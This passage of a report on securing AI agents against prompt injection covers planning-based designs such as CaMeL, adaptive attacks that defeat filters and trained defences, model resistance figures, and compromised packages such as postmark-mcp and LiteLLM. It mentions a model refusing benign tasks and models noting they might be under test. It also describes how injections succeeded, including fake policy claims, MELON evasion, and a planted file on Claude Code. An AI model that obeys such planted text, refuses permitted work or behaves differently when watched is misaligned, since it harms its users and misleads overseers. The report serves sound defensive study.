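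The reply is another weak point because the quarantined model drafts it after reading the hostile text. It could promise a refund the firm never agreed to, or include a scam link if the customer had pasted in text from someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn of "screenshot attacks", in which a user gets a company's chatbot to write something embarrassing and publishes it. The firm could avoid most of this by having code fill in a standard letter with the order number and amount.

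The email can also affect which of the planned steps run, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. This does little harm in the refund program, because one branch pays only for goods that have reached the warehouse and the other asks an employee. But if a branch closed an account or waived a fee, an attacker would only need to put the right words in the email to trigger it.

A badly chosen policy can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones, as Xiang and colleagues show with the money-transfer rule used in CaMeL's tests. The rule requires the recipient to come from the user, so it would block a request to pay a genuine bill if the payee's name appeared only in the bill. But if the user asked the agent to repay Joe for flowers and the agent looked up their price online, a hostile web page could inflate the amount, and the rule would still allow the payment because the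 user named Joe.

The labels can also miss influences. Suppose a program marks an email "normal" unless it mentions an injury. If it doesn't, the word "normal" may keep a trusted label even though the email determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues report this kind of gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered on purpose. They also point out that the deployed form of FIDES, another label-based design, treats data as trusted when its label has been forgotten. The firm would be safer treating unlabelled data as untrusted.

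None of these designs protects a person from false information in a summary. An employee could read a misleading summary of a supplier's email and pay the wrong account without the assistant making any forbidden tool call.

### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in the original 2025 tests, compared with 84% for the same agent without it. The tests used AgentDojo, a suite of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The protected agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. If the mail-order firm paid €10 a day to process its messages, a similar increase would raise that to about €28.

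Developers must also document in advance exactly what every tool returns, because the planning model has to write code that handles each tool's results before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this necessary to get reasonable results, though it only has to be done once for each set of tools.

### Agents that pass work to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still works when several agents share a task. They built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. Each ran CaMeL separately. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

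The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. The coordinator put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

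Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter stops an agent from putting anything derived from a tool's result into another agent's instructions. If the mail-order firm let the support assistant pass questions to an agent that orders stock, the instruction could be "check whether this item is available", with the item's name sent separately as data.

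They compared three set-ups on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attack attempts for each model and set-up:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (excluding tasks it refused) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
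| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The researchers configured no security policies, so these results show how well CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding actions, but not how well it checks the values in permitted actions.

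Peters-Gill and colleagues are generous in concluding that multi-CaMeL only modestly reduces the number of tasks the strongest models complete. GPT-5.5 completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than without CaMeL, while Fable 5 completed about 7 points fewer. On a second test, AssetOpsBench, which involves industrial equipment, Fable 5's completion rate fell by about 20 points and GPT-5.5's by 8. Fable 5's figures in the table also cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the rest even when they contained no attack. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL.

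GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test could not show that CaMeL made it more secure. The researchers warn against relying on that result, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker would adapt. Zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, the mail-order firm would have a 77% chance of at least one successful attack in a year if it received one hostile email a day. The stronger reason to trust multi-CaMeL is that its code prevents untrusted text from adding a step, provided the interpreter works correctly.

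### Attackers who know the design

Most tests of these designs used attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues argue that such tests are weak evidence of security against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and revises the attack. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a model writes the permissions and can widen them during a task. They wrote injections that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it.

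Without a defence, the standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack's milder wording may have made the agent itself less inclined to carry out the harmful action. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

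This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand an adaptive attacker. The researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten attack. They work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same approach, and they call their results preliminary.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a tougher test, in which a program repeatedly rewrote each attack against the defence it faced. The attacks succeeded more than 12% of the time against Progent with two of the three models tested. Against DRIFT, which uses a model to judge whether an action fits the plan, the success rate with one model rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. The paper's own design, also called ROPE, was barely affected. Both Progent and DRIFT let a model that reads outside content help decide what to allow, whereas ROPE makes its final check in ordinary code.

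### Whether the designs remove too much flexibility

Companies buy agents partly for their ability to work out what to do next, which a fixed plan limits. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that tries to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and gets an error message saying the service has moved to a new address. An agent that can change its plan would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request until it gives up. Debugging is even harder with a fixed plan, because each error determines which file the agent should open next.

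Xiang and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan or permissions. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a test suite of 60 open-ended tasks, and Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models.

The four models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that newer models generally cope better with CaMeL's restrictions. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped create *AgentDyn*, so they were testing a competitor on their own benchmark. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who favour CaMeL, also found that most tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Better models will write better plans but still cannot anticipate every error message.

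Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss of flexibility and recommend building agents for specific tasks. This suits the mail-order firm, because handling a refund takes the same few steps every time. It is less useful to a company that wants an agent to investigate unfamiliar software faults.

ROPE lets the agent change its plan but checks the values it uses. Developers list every tool setting through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each a default rule about where its value may come from. For each task, a model that reads only trusted information can adjust these rules. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, the rules can accept values from emails sent from her verified address. Before the agent takes an action that changes anything, ordinary code checks that each protected value appears in an accepted source.

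When there was no attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of *AgentDyn*'s tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 18.3% with DRIFT. ROPE reduced the success rate of attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%. Much of its advantage over DRIFT in completing tasks came from using a far stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to adjust the rules. When three cheaper models adjusted them instead, GPT-4o-mini completed 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks.

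ROPE's failures resemble problems the mail-order firm would have. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because it could not distinguish a genuine number from a planted one. In another, ROPE let the agent send a colleague a phishing link because the user had named the colleague and the message could contain any text.

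Refusing the payment would help the firm, given the invoice fraud that Barracuda found. The firm can keep each supplier's account number in its own records and have an employee phone the supplier about any change.

A different design, *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), lets the main agent choose its next step but keeps the raw text of tool results out of its prompt. A temporary worker agent handles each tool call, reads the result separately and returns only values in an agreed format. In an ordinary agent, a hostile instruction stays in the prompt and can influence every later step. Wen and colleagues found that in four-step tasks with no defence, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived in the first step and 5.9% when it arrived in the third.

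AgentSys reduced the attack success rate to 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on ASB, another test suite. When there was no attack, it completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. Isolation therefore need not make an agent less useful, at least on tests like AgentDojo that rarely require a new plan. The format check has the same limit as CaMeL's labels, since a false account number can have the correct format.

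Xiang and colleagues would leave only narrow decisions to a model, such as judging changes to an agent's plan. The model would see a short, structured description of the proposed change, such as the old and new addresses of the billing service, instead of the web page that prompted it. They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. If the agent needs a company's fourth-quarter revenue, for example, the program could accept only a number from the right cell of a table and ignore the rest of the page. They acknowledge that a model's judgement cannot give a complete guarantee, and aim to make simple attacks fail and serious ones difficult.

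That is a reasonable aim for a coding agent in a sandbox, whose work a developer will review, but not for refunds, which fixed code can check. The hardest cases arise when an outsider's text has to determine the action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and adds any proposed meeting to the calendar. They know of no reliable way to tell which of these tasks an organisation can secure. An unwanted calendar entry does little damage, so the firm could accept that risk, but it should ask a person to confirm a payment.

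### Choosing a pattern

A firm can start with the most restrictive pattern that still completes the task, and combine it with its existing permission limits and approvals. The first five rows draw mainly on the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and the rest on the 2026 work.

| Task | Suitable pattern | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions, such as where a parcel is | Action-selector | Make the assistant choose the wrong item from the list |
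| Sort many documents, such as invoices or CVs | Map-reduce | Change the result for the document that contains it |
| Answer customers from the firm's own product data | Context minimisation | Affect which products the software looks up |
| Send a named colleague information from a calendar or files | Plan-then-execute, or a program with a quarantined model | Change the content of the message |
| Handle refund emails | A fixed program, a quarantined model and checks on where values came from | Make a false claim, or affect the reply if a model drafts it |
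| Pass a customer's question to another agent | Separate inputs for instructions and data, as in multi-CaMeL | Supply false data, or affect which planned step runs |
| Follow instructions in a named colleague's email | Checks on each sensitive value, as in ROPE | Affect unprotected fields, such as the text of a message |
| Investigate an unfamiliar software fault | Isolated worker agents in a sandbox, with a developer's review | Mislead the agent about the cause or the repair |
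| Pay a supplier whose account number appears only in the invoice | None of these; an employee confirms the number by phone | Deceive an employee who skips the call |

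## How much filters and model training reduce the risk

A company that buys a finished assistant usually cannot rebuild it around a fixed plan and a quarantined model, but it can choose a model that resists hostile instructions and filter its input. These defences stop most crude attacks, and the best models of late 2026 resist far more attacks than those of a year earlier. Attackers who keep revising their wording still get through, so the protection depends heavily on how many attempts they can make.

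### Marking untrusted text

"Spotlighting" changes how outside text looks, so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions developed at Microsoft:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text and tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so a customer's email might begin "My^lamp^arrived^broken".
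- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents, each containing a simple instruction to drop the task and reply with one keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction 50% to 60% of the time when summarising. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. The researchers advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbol can type it into an email, making the next sentence seem to come from the developer.

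According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. If so, its marks help more by garbling a hostile instruction than by showing the model who wrote it, and an attacker can look for wording that still works.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first and the user's requests second, while text in a web page or tool result has no authority. Training exposes the model to many documents with planted instructions and rewards it for ignoring them and finishing its original task.

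The planted instructions need to be varied. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack. OpenAI tries to get variety from GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. A dishonest customer might try similar things at the mail-order firm.

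### Classifiers and banned phrases

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads each message and estimates whether it contains an injection. The surrounding software can then block the message or send it to an employee. Google uses classifiers in Gemini alongside other protections, such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm actions.

A simpler filter blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against this because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The hostile email to the mail-order firm, which asks for other customers' addresses "so the case can be closed", contains no phrase that a sensible list would ban. But the list would block a message from an honest customer who writes "please ignore my previous instructions and deliver to my office". A classifier can recognise some rewordings that a list would miss,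 but it is trained on known attacks and can miss new ones, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Most developers of these defences had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Two of the defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The other ten concerned prompt injection:

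- Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it.
- StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist injected instructions.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers.
- Data Sentinel and MELON check whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls as before.

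The main attack on agents was a program that wrote hostile messages, checked how the agent responded, scored the results and rewrote the most promising versions. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. Against a classifier, it also received the classifier's confidence score. For some other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

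The new attacks succeeded far more often than those in the original papers. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, and from below 2% in Microsoft's tests to above 95% against Spotlighting. Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks, but the attackers got past both it and StruQ in every case.

Some of these papers used different tests. For a fairer comparison, the table shows results for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same simulated office tasks from AgentDojo.

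| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
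| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard gave the most protection but roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. PromptGuard had little effect on ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks. The choice of model mattered more than most of the filters, since the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence.

Many successful messages presented the harmful action as a step the user's request required. One that got past Protect AI cited a company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a "temporary tracking file". To beat MELON, the program wrote instructions that applied only if the agent was not summarising.

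These attackers had more help than a stranger writing to the support mailbox, who sees only the replies. But a patient criminal could buy the same model and filter and practise on them in private. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the program attacked, the human contestants together broke all of them, while the program broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of these attacks cannot succeed when the agent settles its plan before reading outside text.

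### What later tests found

Tests in 2026 confirmed that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though many of these tests gave the attacker fewer resources. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

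*CounterSteer* (2026) allowed only six rounds of rewriting. Attacks on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 53% with a newer version of PromptGuard, 17% with PIGuard and 16% with SecAlign training. When PIGuard protected a different model, Qwen3-30B, 36% of attacks succeeded, so a firm cannot assume that a filter's results will carry over to its own assistant.

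The most encouraging result comes from *SecPO* (2026), which trained a small open-weight model against attacks that adapt. Before this training, two attack programs with 800 attempts each succeeded 89.1% and 84.6% of the time. Afterwards, both rates were about 12%. These results come from *SecPO*'s own tests, and an attacker using a method not tested there might do better.

### Results for the latest models

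Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates mean little unless the reader knows how the model was tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of attempts when GPT-Red sends it the injection directly. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan instead hides instructions in content the model reads and allows 15 attempts. Attackers succeed against the same model 20.0% of the time on this benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes that figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark.

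The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In a separate browser test, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards. With auto mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attacks on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded less often than those on Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards (0.93%), but more often on Gray Swan's benchmark (5.9%). Because the models rank differently in the two tests, a firm needs results for a setting like its own.

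In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind published a harder test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had observed that recent Gemini models and some Claude models had almost stopped failing on attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a ranking of the best attempts. It tries to make the target call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request, for instance to record a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor.

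The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model could not pass the test just by recognising a crime. The results therefore do not show how often an attacker could steal data. They may still be a good guide for the mail-order firm, because a fraudulent refund looks as ordinary as the actions tested.

The table gives each result with its conditions. The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the models. The figures for Opus 4.8 are from VentureBeat.

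| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an adaptive attacker | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of coding, tools and screen control | 1 | Apparently off | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | Up to 15 | Apparently off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given in press reports | Off | 3.7% |
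| Claude Opus 5 | The same | Not given in press reports | On | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 simulated tool tasks, with a group of attacking agents | Up to 150 | Off | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same | Up to 320 | Off | 34% |

Argon was by far the most resistant model in Google's test. With 150 attempts, the attacking agents broke 66% of scenarios for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95% to 99% for three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In a smaller test by Kurakin and colleagues on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's safeguards switched on, a version of their attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

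Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, also newer than Opus 5, scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Those scores come from OpenAI's own tests, so they do not show whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than a Claude model.

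Models may also behave differently when they treat a task as a possible test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the output of Anthropic's two November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, mentioned this possibility more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

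A perfect test score does not guarantee that an agent is secure. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode, and none of the firm's attacks succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, explains that Johann Rehberger, working independently, then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Rehberger built an ordinary-looking website and asked Claude to summarise a page. The site refused Claude's first request, so Claude fetched the page with a command-line tool and received a compressed folder. Claude refused to run the unknown program inside and wrote its own script instead. But it ran the script in Rehberger's folder, where he had left a file with the same name as a standard system component, and the script loaded that file. Rehberger never told Claude to do anything harmful,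 so a filter had no hostile instruction to find.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic has described an adaptive attacker succeeding 1% of the time as a meaningful risk. An attacker could send the mail-order firm 100 emails in an afternoon. If each email has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

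Real attempts are not independent, so the formula, which assumes they are, exaggerates the effect of repeated attempts. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeds 4.7% of the time. The formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios can probably be breached in a few attempts, while others resist almost all of them.

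It can also understate the effect when the attacker learns. In Google's test, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At the same pace, they would have succeeded in about 26% by 320 attempts, but the actual figure was 34%, so the attacking agents seem to have improved as they went along.

Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

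An attacker can also build up to a request over a conversation. Cisco tested 15 models by typing messages directly to them, so its figures are not comparable with those for hidden instructions. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a firm cannot work out one rate from the other. If the mail-order firm offers a chat window, it needs test results for conversations.

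### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the mail-order firm buys a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. The firm receives 1,000 messages a day, of which one is hostile. On an average day, the classifier produces 0.95 correct alerts and 9.99 false ones (999 × 0.01). About 9% of its alerts are therefore real (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99)).

Catching 99% of attacks would barely change the share of alerts that are real, which would still be about 9%. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest messages, about half of its alerts would be real. Buyers should therefore ask about false alarms as closely as missed attacks, and measure both on their own mail.

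An employee could check eleven alerts a day in about 22 minutes, at two minutes each. Automatic blocking would stop about 3,600 legitimate messages a year. A company with 100,000 messages a day and the same false alarm rate would get about 1,000 false alerts a day, too many for one person to check properly.

The filter could still be worthwhile. If one hostile email arrives each day and the filter catches 95% of them, about 18 get through in a year. If each email that reaches the model has a 1% chance of hijacking it, the filter cuts the chance of at least one hijack in a year from 97% to about 17%. This assumes that the emails that pass the filter are no more likely than the others to fool the model. An attacker who writes emails to beat both the filter and the model will succeed more often, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

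### Whether better models will be enough

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that the attack success rate falls to "~0" when a resistant model is combined with injection detectors and auto mode. Anthropic sells these products, but Google's test also somewhat supports the view that better models will make the problem manageable. Kurakin and colleagues had several Gemini models attack one another, with up to 150 attempts per scenario. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood an attacker built on the same model in 17% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon withstood an attacker built on Argon in 87%. Argon also withstood every attack from the three weaker Gemini models, which suggests that defence has improved faster than attack, at least in this model family.

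The NCSC considers none of these improvements a guarantee, because the model still has no boundary between instructions and data. The developers largely agree. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is "completely immune" and that it aims to make attacks harder and costlier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The practical disagreement is about whether a low attack success rate justifies giving an assistant more access.

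How much a low success rate helps depends on what one successful attack can do. At a 1% success rate and one hostile email a day, the mail-order firm should expect three or four hijacks a year. With its new limits on refunds and records, the firm could probably tolerate them. Without those limits, each hijack could leak thousands of customer records, and even a model ten times as resistant would leak records about once every three years. The evidence therefore favours the NCSC's advice to put fixed limits first. The optimists are right that the choice of model also matters, because the best and worst models in the same test differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

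A firm should buy these defences to reduce the number of hijacks and make each one harder for the attacker. Nasr and colleagues, who defeated every classifier they tested, still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of what Google found on the public web. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. For the mail-order firm, a more resistant model is probably the better first purchase, since it adds no false alerts for staff to review. It need not be the most expensive model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick and repetitive work, has also become more resistant.

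## Checking third-party tools, packages and suppliers

Permission limits and fixed plans work only if the software that enforces them does what the organisation expects, and other people write most of it. The mail-order firm wrote the rules for its support assistant, but it rents the model and downloads much of the remaining code from public libraries where anyone can publish. An attacker who controls part of that code can compromise the assistant without having to fool the model.

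### What the firm takes on trust

| Part | What the firm relies on |
|---|---|
| Model service | The supplier handles customers' messages as agreed and does not change the model without notice |
| Agent framework, the ready-made code that runs the model and passes on its tool calls | It makes only the calls the firm allows and keeps the firm's access keys secret |
| MCP servers and plugins, which connect the assistant to services such as email | They do what their descriptions say and nothing else |
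| Packages, the pieces of shared code inside all of these | Each new version comes from the real developers |
| Extensions in the developers' code editors | They do not misuse the developers' access |
| Configuration files, which tell a coding agent how to behave and which programs to start | Nobody has tampered with them |

Configuration files are easy to overlook because many look like notes. But a coding agent follows some of them as instructions, and the software around it may run commands they contain.

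### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a commercial email service with its own MCP server. Someone copied that server's code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public library for JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

The connector added the extra recipient after the model had written its tool call, so the model could not have detected it. A more resistant model or an injection filter would not have helped. The mail-order firm's rule that replies go only to the signed-in customer would also fail if the firm applied it before passing the message to the connector. The firm would have to check the recipients of the messages the connector sends.

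Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week. It estimated that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The estimate assumes that a fifth of the downloads were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi sells a product that screens such packages, and nobody has confirmed the number of victims.

Checking the publisher would have prevented the theft. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so anyone who looked for the package in Postmark's official documentation would not have found it. A firm that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have stayed safe until it updated, and a developer who compared the two versions would have seen the new line. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept sending him emails.

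### mcp-remote

An honest mistake can also make a connector dangerous. The program mcp-remote lets an AI application on someone's computer use an MCP server elsewhere. When it connects, the server may give it a web address where the user can sign in. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that a malicious server could send a specially written address that made the computer run a command instead. The attacker could run any command on Windows, and could start programs on macOS and Linux but with less control over what they did.

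The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the developer fixed it in 0.1.16. GCVE records that CISA knew of no exploitation on 9 July 2025, but that was the day the flaw became public.

The main remedy is to update, so a firm that kept the software on one version and forgot about it would have kept the flaw. Connecting only to approved servers would have given some protection even before anyone knew of the flaw, provided that nobody hijacked one of those servers. The connection also has to use HTTPS, which encrypts it. JFrog warns that people tend to trust servers inside their own network and connect to them without encryption, which would let an attacker on the same network take over the traffic.

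### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to call many companies' models. Dozens of agent frameworks depend on it, including CrewAI and Microsoft's GraphRAG, so a firm may run LiteLLM without having chosen it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the package's developers used when preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

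The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, version 1.82.8 ran its code whenever Python started, including during installation. It could therefore steal secrets from a computer even if nobody ever used LiteLLM on it.

Published accounts disagree about the size of the attack:

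| Account | Time online | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| Help Net Security, summarising OWASP | 3 hours | Nearly 47,000 |

PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because it runs the package repository and removed the files. Help Net Security's version seems to combine the longer period with FutureSearch's count for the shorter one. It also blames an autonomous attack bot, which neither PyPI nor LiteLLM mentions. The download figures don't measure the number of victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times. A firm checking its own computers should use the widest period. LiteLLM told users to check anything installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

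A lock file would have protected most users. It records the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents that changes if anyone alters them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version because they had no fixed version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. LiteLLM's own ready-made server image was unaffected because its developers had fixed the versions inside it.

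PyPI also recommends a waiting period, for example three days, before installing any new version. That would have been more than enough here and for telnyx, another package in the same campaign, which was online for 3 hours 42 minutes. But a waiting period works only if someone else finds the malware first. FutureSearch says the LiteLLM attack became visible because a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself. A quiet change like the one in postmark-mcp could easily go unnoticed for longer than three days.

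### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

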